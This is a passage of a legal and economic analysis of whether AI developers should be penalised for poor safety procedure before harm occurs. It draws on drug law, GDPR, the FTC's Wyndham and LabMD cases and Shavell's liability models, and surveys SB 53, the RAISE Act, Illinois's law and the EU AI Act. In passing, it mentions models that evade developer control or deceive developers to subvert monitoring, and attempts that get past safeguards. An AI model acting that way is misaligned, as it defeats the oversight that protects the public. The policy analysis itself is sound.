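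Courts also base sentences for these offences largely on the danger involved. The Sentencing Council's *Organisations breach of duty of employer towards employees and non employees*, which applies in England and Wales, states that "the offence is in creating a risk of harm", and the starting point for the sentence depends on how serious and how likely the possible harm was. An organisation that had safety systems but did not follow them properly is more culpable than one whose failings were minor and isolated.

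Under a duty like the one in section 3, an outdated AI safety framework would only be evidence. A prosecutor would have to identify an actual risk, for example that the new model could help criminals break into hospital computers and that safeguards designed for the old model would not prevent this. Under a duty to plan, the company's failure to plan for the new model could itself be the breach, which would make the case simpler.

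### Medicines

American drug law goes further and makes a drug's legality depend partly on how it was made. Under *21 U.S.C. § 351*, a drug is "adulterated" if it contains any filthy or decomposed substance, if it was prepared in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it, or if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to "current good manufacturing practice". A batch made in a factory that did not follow good practice is therefore adulterated even if every pill tests pure. Shipping that batch to another state would be illegal under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts*.

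This is less harsh than it seems on a company whose drug is good, because usually nobody can be sure that it is. Suppose ten vials in a batch of 10,000 contain bacteria. Testing a vial means opening it, so the manufacturer can test only a few. If it picks 20 at random, there is about a 98% chance that all 20 will be clean. To have a 95% chance of finding even one bad vial, it would have to open about 2,600, more than a quarter of the batch. Each test also finds only the kinds of contamination it is designed to find.

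A manufacturer with clean equipment, trained staff and regular checks has good reason to trust the vials it hasn't tested. It also needs records, because without them nobody can later confirm that staff followed the procedure. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §351*, good manufacturing practice also includes oversight, quality controls and managing the risks of raw materials. The word "current" in "current good manufacturing practice" means that a factory cannot rely forever on methods that were good enough when it opened.

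Part of this reasoning fits AI models well. No developer can test every request users might send, and a dangerous answer may appear only with unusual wording or late in a long conversation. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A developer that makes 1,000 random attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but with millions of users, some attempts will probably succeed. How the developer chose its tests and responded to the results is therefore useful evidence about behaviour it never tested.

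But manufacturing controls mainly exist to stop one vial from differing from the next, and every copy of a model is the same. Testing also doesn't use up a model, so a developer can run millions of tests on exactly the model it plans to release, which can reveal much more than testing vials can. The comparison works better if a developer changes the model after testing, because the old results then describe a product it no longer sells.

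A more serious difference is that good manufacturing practice keeps a factory's output consistent with a drug that has already been through clinical trials. AI developers have no method that reliably produces a safe model. A developer could follow every step in its framework and still release a dangerous model, because the steps might be wrong. So the drug rule better supports penalising a developer for skipping its tests than treating a developer as safe because it completed them.

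Copying the drug rule would also involve much more than fining developers. A factory cannot legally sell an adulterated batch, so the equivalent rule for AI would keep a model off the market until its developer had fixed the procedure. SB 53 does not make the model itself unlawful.

### Data security

An organisation can breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) through inadequate security even if nobody steals any data. Article 32 requires technical and organisational security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. It lists regular testing of those measures among the steps that may be appropriate. Under Article 5(2), an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data must also be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including security. An organisation with good security but no way of showing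 it could therefore be in breach. The maximum fine is higher for breaching Article 5 (€20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater) than for breaching Article 32 (€10 million or 2%).

The United States has no general federal law like this. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has instead relied on a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice counts as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Most companies the FTC has accused of poor data security have settled, but the hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD took their cases to federal appeals courts.

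Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC's complaint, they took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card details as readable text and that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both the username and the password. It also alleged that Wyndham knowingly let a hotel connect to its network with an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. After the first attack, according to the complaint, Wyndham did not check its network for the hackers' malware, which they then used again.

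In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's argument that a company does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. The court noted that the statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so conduct can be unfair before anyone is hurt. The complaint described customers who had already lost money, so the court did not have to apply this reading to a company whose bad security had harmed no one.

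Wyndham also complained that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. Under the US Constitution, the government cannot punish people under a rule that gives them no fair notice of what it forbids. But the Third Circuit said that a civil law on business conduct fails this test only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Under the ban on unfair practices, a company must weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. That leaves some borderline cases, but the court said that companies are not entitled to a rule that eliminates them all. It was enough that Wyndham could reasonably have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair.

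The alleged facts made this a fairly easy case. The FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewalls at critical points, rather than weak ones, and of not encrypting some customer files at all. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook that advised against many of these practices, and it had already brought a similar complaint against CardSystems Solutions. By the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham had reason to know that its security might be unlawful. But the court was only deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it took the FTC's allegations as true and did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law.

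LabMD's case involved a smaller lapse. Someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, dates of birth, social security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. A data security company downloaded the file in 2008, offered LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

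An FTC administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him. They decided that the disclosure itself harmed privacy and that leaving the file exposed was likely to cause substantial injury, whether or not anyone had misused it. Although LabMD was no longer operating, they ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with independent assessments every two years. The order would have lasted at least until 2036.

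In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but it struck down the FTC's order because the order did not say clearly what the company had to do. Clarity was necessary because a company that breaks such an order faces severe penalties. The court imagined the FTC returning to complain that LabMD had left out some measure, "x". Equally qualified experts for the two sides would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs x, and the judge could not tell from the order who was right. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the judge was in effect running LabMD's business. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been specific enough.

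Boshell writes in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the ruling cast doubt on many of the FTC's existing security orders, which also tend to rely on general standards and evolving industry practice.

### How vague a rule on procedure can be

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different stages of a case. *Wyndham* is about whether a company has broken a general law, and *LabMD* is about what a regulator can order the company to do afterwards. A legislature can therefore penalise "inadequate" or "unreasonable" procedures as long as companies can foresee roughly what might count, but an order backed by penalties must be much more precise.

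An AI developer's fair notice argument would be weakest if the developer had no procedure at all, or had ignored the same problem after an earlier incident. A developer with mediocre procedures would have a better argument than Wyndham did. Wyndham could learn from a government guidebook and earlier complaints, while the laws on frontier AI are so new that developers have very little guidance and very few past complaints to draw on. The developer's own framework could fill part of this gap, because a company can hardly claim it had no notice of a step it promised in writing to take. But this works only if the promise is clear, and many frameworks are vague.

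*LabMD* would matter more if a judge ordered a developer to change its practices. An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards" would have the same flaw as the FTC's order. A court could much more easily enforce an order to repeat a named set of cybersecurity tests before each release and to update the framework within 30 days of any model exceeding a stated score. But that order might go out of date within a year as models improved, and the regulator would then have to ask the court to revise it.

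The *LabMD* decision does not bind California's courts or prevent a state from seeking a penalty for a past breach of a statute. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by asking for a fine for the past breach and a short list of specific changes.

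## Arguments for and against penalising procedure before harm occurs

Even if a legislature can lawfully fine a company for poor procedure, it could instead wait until somebody is hurt and leave the victims to sue. Officials would then not have to inspect companies that never cause harm or decide in advance what a good safety framework contains. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, made the best-known case against relying on lawsuits alone.

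Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety rules on four points: whether companies or the authorities know more about a risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they do, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. He suggested that lawsuits can mostly deal with typical accidents, but that the law should directly constrain activities with large hazards to health or the environment. Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs like this:

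1. A company takes care to the extent that carelessness would cost it something.
2. The threat of damages costs a company too little if the harm would exceed its assets, if victims are unlikely to sue, or if nobody can trace the harm to its cause.
3. Severe harm from an AI model might have all three of these features.
4. So the threat of damages gives developers too little reason to prevent severe harm, and the law should impose duties that apply before it happens.

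Treating companies as purely self-interested is a simplification, since many people at AI developers worry about these risks regardless of their company's interests. But the law also has to work for companies with less scrupulous managers.

### When the threat of damages is too weak

Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it would owe. As Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. His corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the station when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

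Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem in a formula. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company's spending (x) rises, and q is the chance that victims sue. The last term is the smaller of the harm (h) and the company's assets (y). Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) × h, its spending plus the full expected harm. The two formulas match only if victims always sue and the company can always pay. Otherwise the shortfalls multiply, so a company whose assets equal a tenth of the harm and whose victims sue half the time faces only a twentieth of the expected harm it imposes on others.

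The argument that AI developers may lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause holds only for very large harms. If a model helps a thief steal $20 million, a large developer can pay, and ordinary liability should give it about the right incentive to take care. But a cyberattack that shut down power grids in several countries might cost more than any developer owns.

Victims are more likely to sue after a disaster that costs thousands of people a lot of money, because lawyers would compete to represent them. Lawsuits are less likely when a harm is spread thinly, for example if a model made millions of fraudulent emails slightly more persuasive. Shavell (2008) gives a remedy for this in *Liability for Accidents*. If victims successfully sue only a quarter of the time, courts can multiply damages by four so that the company's expected payment equals the harm. But this has no effect if the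 company already owes more than it can pay.

Tracing the cause of harm could be harder or easier than with pollution. An attacker might use several models, including one that runs on his own computer and leaves the developer no record. But if he uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of exactly what he asked and what he got. Other companies also adapt models and build them into products, so a court might struggle to decide whose lapse caused the harm. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer doesn't know how a model will eventually be used, and the business using it may not know about weaknesses the developer knows of.

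If the harm is large enough, however, the limit on a company's assets is enough to support the argument without the other two features.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. It could cut that chance to 0.02% by spending $300 million a year on a precaution.

The precaution cuts the annual risk of a $500 billion loss by 0.08 percentage points. That reduction is worth $400 million a year to society, which is more than the precaution's $300 million cost. But the developer has only $50 billion in assets, so it can lose at most $50 billion, and the same reduction is worth only $40 million to it. It would need another $260 million of incentive to break even.

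Regulatory penalties could make up the missing $260 million. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, that would take 260 proven violations a year. If the developer's annual turnover is also $50 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, and about a 17% chance of paying it each year would be enough. Fines can work here where damages fail because the developer can pay them, so a fairly likely fine of $1.5 billion influences it more than a very unlikely bill for $500 billion.

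The example assumes that the developer cares only about its average financial result and has no insurance. It also assumes that the developer is strictly liable, so it owes damages even if it took the precaution, that victims always sue and win, and that the regulator fines the developer only if the precaution is missing. Changing some of these assumptions gives the following results.

| Assumptions | Value of the precaution to the developer | Missing incentive | Violations at $1 million each | Yearly chance needed of a $1.5 billion fine |
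|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $40 million | $260 million | 260 | 17% |
| Negligence instead of strict liability | $50 million | $250 million | 250 | 17% |
| Victims win only half the time | $20 million | $280 million | 280 | 19% |
| Assets of $200 billion | $160 million | $140 million | 140 | 9% |

Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive than strict liability because a developer that takes the precaution escapes liability, even for the 0.02% risk that remains. Shavell found the same pattern in his general model. The threat of damages alone would be enough to induce the precaution if the developer had $300 billion in assets under negligence, or $375 billion under strict liability. The argument therefore applies much less to the largest technology companies than to a stand-alone developer.

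A disaster would ruin a developer's reputation, and its staff would not want to cause one. The example leaves out both factors, which would shrink the gap. Other omitted factors would widen it. The chance of the disaster over five years is only about 0.5%, so a manager who skips the precaution will almost certainly have collected a bonus and moved on before anything happens. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that frontier developers are racing for market share, and that a company may take less care if it expects a government bailout.

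The result depends most on the probabilities, which nobody can measure this precisely. If the true risk were half as large, and the precaution reduced it from 0.05% to 0.01%, the precaution would be worth only $200 million to society, less than it costs. A regulator that fined the developer for skipping it would make things worse. The example illustrates why the threat of damages can be too weak, but a legislature cannot use it to decide how large a fine should be.

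### Who knows more about the risk

Shavell also gives a reason to prefer liability. Companies often know their own risks better than a regulator does. In his 1983 model, the regulator knows how risks vary across an industry but not how risky each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Companies with below-average risks then spend too much on care, and those with above-average risks spend too little. The threat of damages avoids this problem because each company responds to what it knows about its own risks.

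In the model, it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would if nobody could sue, and the threat of damages leads riskier companies to exceed it. That threat adds nothing only if it is very weak. For AI, this suggests leaving everyday harms mostly to the courts and relying on rules for catastrophes, where a company with a $40 million incentive will not spend $300 million on a precaution.

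Procedural duties are partly meant to compensate for what regulators don't know. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) studied rules that make companies analyse their own risks and plan how to control them, instead of prescribing a technology or a result. They argued that such rules suit industries where companies differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure results. Both are true of frontier AI. The developer uses its own knowledge to write a safety framework, and the regulator checks that the framework exists and has been followed, but the regulator still has to know enough to tell a good plan from a bad one.

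It is also unclear how well developers know their own risks. According to Reed and colleagues, regulation assumes that people at the regulated company can foresee and control the risks, and AI systems that act autonomously weaken both assumptions. An AI agent's behaviour can drift as the agent interacts with other systems. Liability has the same problem, because a company cannot respond to the threat of damages by preventing harm it has not foreseen. If anything, this uncertainty favours a duty to test models and keep testing them, since tests can produce knowledge that neither developers nor regulators yet have.

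Regulators sometimes know things that companies don't. A government might learn from its intelligence services that a criminal group is trying to use AI models against hospitals. In an extension of his model, Shavell shows that if companies underestimate a danger like this, the threat of damages does even less to make them careful, and a regulatory standard can correct the mistake. Companies can also be too optimistic about facts they do have. Trout considers overconfidence common in the AI industry, which is young and has many start-ups funded by venture capital.

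Shavell also argued later, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), that liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation. He imagines restaurants that can each install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers cut the long-term chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would do $100,000 of harm, so they prevent $3,000 of harm on average. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court has to check only after a fire, which 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant. The owners still install the sprinklers, because without them they would expect to pay $4,000 in damages.

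A regulator could save money by inspecting restaurants at random, but Shavell shows that courts would still have a cost advantage. He also concludes that courts can afford to examine a company's conduct in more detail than inspectors can.

This works only because the restaurants can pay for the damage their fires cause. Shavell accepts that regulation may be better where companies could not pay for the harm or where its cause is hard to prove. There are also far fewer frontier developers than restaurants. In the worked example, the precaution's benefits exceed its cost by $100 million a year, so checking a single developer would be worthwhile if it cost less than that each year. Cost is therefore a good reason not to inspect every small company that uses AI, but a weak reason not to inspect the largest developers.

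### Two careless companies, one of them unlucky

Some people would support penalties for bad procedure even if they deterred nobody, because it seems unfair for a company to escape punishment just because it was lucky. For example, two developers might release more capable models without updating their safeguards, and a criminal might use one of the models to shut down a hospital network while nobody tries this with the other. The managers of both companies would have taken the same risk with the same information, but if the law responds only to harm, a stranger's decision could ruin one company while the other faces no penalty.

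Most people believe we should not blame anyone for things outside their control, yet most also blame a reckless driver who kills a child more than an equally reckless driver who gets home safely. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in a pair of papers in 1976. English driving law compromises by punishing both drivers but giving the one who kills a heavier sentence.

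The fairness argument is incomplete. The state could treat the two companies equally by being more lenient with the unlucky one, so supporters must also argue that carelessness deserves a penalty even when it causes no harm. Equal treatment does not require both companies to pay the same total, because only the unlucky one has to compensate the hospital. The argument supports a similar regulatory penalty for both, plus damages from the company that caused harm.

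Harm can also be evidence of carelessness. If careless developers cause more accidents than careful ones, a developer that has had an accident is more likely to have been careless, which is a sensible reason to investigate it first. But once investigators have examined the procedures of two developers and found the same lapse, an accident at one of them adds little evidence about how careless either was.

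The main objection to penalising procedure before harm occurs is that punishment without a victim needs a special justification. A penalty takes a company's money and usually implies blame, and the state normally justifies this by pointing to somebody the company has wronged. John Stuart Mill thought that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. His principle leaves room for penalties for dangerous procedure, because prevention has to come before the harm, but only if there is a real connection between the lapse and some harm that might follow.

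There is often a good case for penalising a developer before harm occurs. A developer that releases a dangerous model with outdated safeguards exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. It also gains an advantage over more careful competitors, since a company that skips a $300 million precaution has another $300 million to spend on chips. Neither point applies to a developer that upgrades its safeguards promptly but forgets to update the document describing them, because this puts nobody in more danger and saves the company almost nothing. A regulator can still reasonably object, because outsiders cannot supervise a company whose documents are wrong. But this justifies a deadline and perhaps a modest fine, not a penalty based on the cost of a catastrophe.

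### Paper compliance

A more practical objection is that companies may respond to these penalties by improving their paperwork and little else. Kimberly Krawiec made an influential version of this argument about American law, which often treats companies more leniently if they have internal compliance programmes. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she argued that there was little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and that many may be window dressing that companies use to limit their liability.

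The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar when she studied American employers and civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but contained little detail on how to comply, so employers created equal opportunity policies and complaint procedures. Over time, judges came to treat these as signs of fair treatment, often without looking closely at whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped decide what the law required of them.

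The same could happen in frontier AI law. SB 53 builds on frameworks that developers designed for themselves. If courts and regulators then judge each framework by what other developers do, the industry will have largely set its own standard.

Larger fines would not solve the problem, because a penalty improves safety only if taking the precaution is the cheapest way to avoid it. Suppose the developer in the worked example can avoid a fine either by taking the $300 million precaution or by paying lawyers and technical writers $2 million to produce an impressive framework. It will choose the framework, however large the fine is. The yearly chance of disaster stays at 0.1%, and people who trust the framework may become less watchful.

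The wording of the duty matters at least as much as the size of the fine. Dinosaur Merchant Bank's yearly reviews of its alert settings could have satisfied a rule that required only reviews, but not the rule that its surveillance be effective. An AI regulator enforcing an effectiveness rule would need staff who could understand a developer's test results. It would also find it harder than the FCA to decide what counts as effective, because experts agree much less about how to make a model safe than about how to monitor share trading.

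Krawiec's criticism applies most strongly to laws that let a company use its documents as a defence. If a framework could excuse a developer from paying damages, one that existed only on paper would leave the public worse off than if there were no law. A law that only adds penalties is less risky, since the developer remains liable for any harm it causes. Shavell makes a related argument against treating compliance with regulations as a defence to negligence, because regulators can't sensibly check as many aspects of a company's conduct as a court can.

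Penalties may also make companies less candid. They could encourage vague frameworks, and staff may hesitate to write down a concern if a regulator could later use the note against the company.

### Evidence from toxic chemicals

If the objection from paper compliance is right, making companies plan will not change much. Lori Bennear tested this by studying American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals, which required each factory to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

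Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to management-based regulations and others not, on changes in the quantity of toxic chemicals they released, their pollution prevention and the number of chemicals they reported. The regulated plants reduced their total releases by more pounds than the others did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards. The rules therefore seem to have changed the plants' operations as well as their paperwork.

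Because the study compares changes over time, lasting differences between plants, such as one factory always being cleaner than its competitors, do not distort the result. But the states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. It is hard to separate these effects completely. A fall in pounds also does not necessarily mean an equal fall in danger, since some chemicals are much more toxic than others.

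The figures also come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution planning, warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Plant managers might understate releases if they think nobody can check, but if they think somebody can, they might start reporting releases they used to leave out, so a plant's figures could rise even while its pollution falls. Bennear's result on source reduction is some reassurance that the change was real, although source reduction is also self-reported.

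Her study is good evidence that planning rules can improve ordinary, measurable behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they prevent rare disasters. A factory releases chemicals all the time and can weigh them, so its managers soon learn whether a plan is working. Using less of a chemical can also save money, whereas an AI developer's safeguards mostly cost money. If ten developers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about one catastrophe per century, so nobody could tell within a few years whether better planning had reduced the risk.

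Legislators could instead ask whether planning duties affect outcomes that can be observed more often, such as how quickly developers fix known weaknesses or how often outside testers get past developers' safeguards. Those measures would give some evidence of whether developers follow their plans, but would not settle whether the plans were good enough.

### The cost to smaller developers

Many of the costs of good procedure do not depend much on a company's size. A developer of any size has to assess its models, write a framework, keep it up to date and answer the regulator's questions. If this costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Large developers may therefore find strict rules less of a burden than their smaller competitors do, and might even benefit from them.

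The American state laws deal with this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This is reasonable for most risks, but it is harder to justify given the argument that the fewer assets a company has, the less it can lose from a lawsuit. In the worked example, the precaution is worth $40 million to a developer with $50 billion in assets but only $800,000 to one with $1 billion. If both had equally dangerous models, the smaller company would have far less reason to be careful, yet the law would impose lighter duties on it.

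Few small companies can afford to train the most capable models, so the burden that procedural duties place on them is a less serious problem for now. The problem would become more serious if training became much cheaper, or if a small company could make somebody else's model more dangerous by adapting it. A legislature could then base the duties on what a model can do instead of on the developer's revenue, and reduce the burden on small companies by providing standard tests and templates. However, templates would also make it easier for companies to comply only on paper.

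### Insurance as an alternative

The threat of damages being too weak does not by itself justify fining companies for poor procedure. Shavell lists several other responses to companies that could not pay for the harm they cause. The law can also hold liable a party with some control over the company, or restrict the activity to companies with enough assets. A government could also tax companies according to the harm they are expected to cause. In the worked example, an asset requirement would be extreme, because under strict liability a developer would need $375 billion before the threat of damages was strong enough. A tax would require the government to estimate each developer's risk, and nobody has that figure.

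Compulsory insurance looks more promising. An insurer that covered the full $500 billion at a fair price would charge $500 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The developer would save $400 million in premiums by spending $300 million on the precaution, so it would take the precaution without needing to be fined.

The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily. The premium and the precaution together would cost it $400 million a year, compared with an average of $50 million if it went uninsured and skipped the precaution. Most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell makes the same point about his injurer with $30,000 in assets, who would spend seven-tenths of the premium on liabilities he could never have paid.

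A law could make insurance compulsory, but it is hard to imagine insurers offering $500 billion of cover to one company. If the law required $100 billion, the precaution would reduce a fair premium by $80 million. The developer would still stand to lose its own $50 billion in a disaster, so its total incentive would be $120 million, three times what it was without insurance but still $180 million too little.

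Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. According to Shavell, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compulsory cover tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful a company is and to weaken them if insurers cannot. Compulsory cover may also shut out companies with few assets. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but has more trouble judging how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Much of what matters at an AI developer is similarly hard to judge, such as whether senior managers take warnings seriously.

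Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, is more optimistic. He points out that insurers have audited their customers' risk management, enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But he acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced their policies to win customers, and that others have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. So insurance does not automatically prevent paper compliance either.

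Trout doubts that a useful insurance market will develop without government help. He proposes an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers. Developers could not satisfy the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that a company owns and uses only for itself. A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in the others' safety, since they would all share the cost of a disaster, but it would have to persuade competitors to show it their most sensitive information.

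Insurers would need much of the same evidence as a regulator, including an up-to-date framework, accurate model reports and some way of checking that staff follow them. They might charge a developer with stale documents a higher premium, or refuse to pay after an accident. Refusal would punish the developer but also leave victims without the insurance money, so a law making insurance compulsory would probably have to stop insurers from using a procedural lapse against victims. Insurers would then have to enforce good procedure before an accident, through premiums and inspections.

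## What the laws on frontier developers penalise

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all chosen penalties rather than compulsory insurance. Under each of their laws, a developer can face a financial penalty for a bad or missing procedure before anyone is harmed. The laws differ in what counts as a lapse, how much the authorities can find out and, most of all, how large the penalties can be.

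In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill stricter than the later American laws, which would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 followed a year later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a July 2025 draft in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and wrote that it took a "light-touch approach" and did not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans. New York and Illinois then adopted much of SB 53's wording.

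### Developers and risks covered

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the thresholds that all three states now share: 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The computing total includes later fine-tuning, and the revenue total includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory that belongs to a rich company counts as a large developer.

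The penalties cover fewer companies than the duties do. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states the main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that published nothing about its frontier model would break SB 53 but owe no penalty under it.

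The state laws also concern only very large harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
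- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a hacker uses a model to shut down a power grid but supervises the model throughout, the attack seems to fall outside this definition, however much damage it does. A developer whose framework omitted that danger might therefore still comply.

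The EU's AI Act covers more companies because it applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task and that other businesses can build into their products. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model has systemic risk, whatever the provider's revenue, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

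| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who faces the main penalties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Not publishing or filing | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm |
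| Not reporting an incident | Yes, but most incidents require harm | As in California | As in California | Yes, for models with systemic risk; incidents require harm |
| False statements | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm | Yes, in answers to the authorities |
| Not following one's own framework | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm | Yes, without harm | Not a separate breach |
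| Other breaches | None | Not registering | Not registering; having no audit | Obstructing an evaluation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for registration | Attorney General; a state agency for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Ceiling | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
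| Private lawsuits for a breach | No, except by employees over retaliation | No | No | The act creates no claim for damages |

An injured person can still sue under other laws. New York's law preserves all existing rights and remedies (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*), and the other two states have equivalent clauses.

### Failing to publish or file a document

A large developer in any of the three states can owe a penalty for failing to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, regardless of harm or intent. This is the clearest process-based liability in the American laws. The documents include the framework and a report on each new or substantially modified model. The developer must also send a state agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and can cover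 models the public has never seen.

To comply, a framework must cover ten subjects. They include the thresholds the developer uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and internal governance.

The laws are less clear about how much a developer has to write about each. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A vague framework that satisfies California's law might therefore fail in New York, although no court has compared the two phrases.

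Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Failing to report an incident

The duty to report critical safety incidents depends mostly on harm. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills somebody, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access to weights. Under the final wording, which New York and Illinois share, a developer would not have to report the theft of even its best model's weights until somebody had been hurt.

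A developer must report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm. This is when a model deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it is exempt.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so keeping an investigation open does not extend the deadline. All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

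A developer does not have to report an incident it never notices. To penalise the developer for failing to notice, a state would have to show that it had broken its own framework, which must describe how it identifies incidents. By contrast, the FCA could fine Dinosaur Merchant Bank for the faulty surveillance itself.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement can violate these rules even if nobody relied on it or lost money because of it.

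The exception applies only if a statement was both "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. If careful tests supported the claim and a new kind of attack later proved it wrong, the developer owes nothing. If the chief executive sincerely believed the claim but had never asked whether anyone had tested the current model, the statement was probably honest but unreasonable, and the exception would not apply. It also would not apply if the tests supported the claim but the company hid other evidence against it.

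SB 53 has no rule on who must prove good faith. The burden of proof could decide a close case, because the company will hold most of the evidence.

A company that wrongly but reasonably says it is following its framework can use the exception to avoid the penalty for the false statement, but it can still owe a penalty for not following the framework. The New York and Illinois laws contain the same exception.

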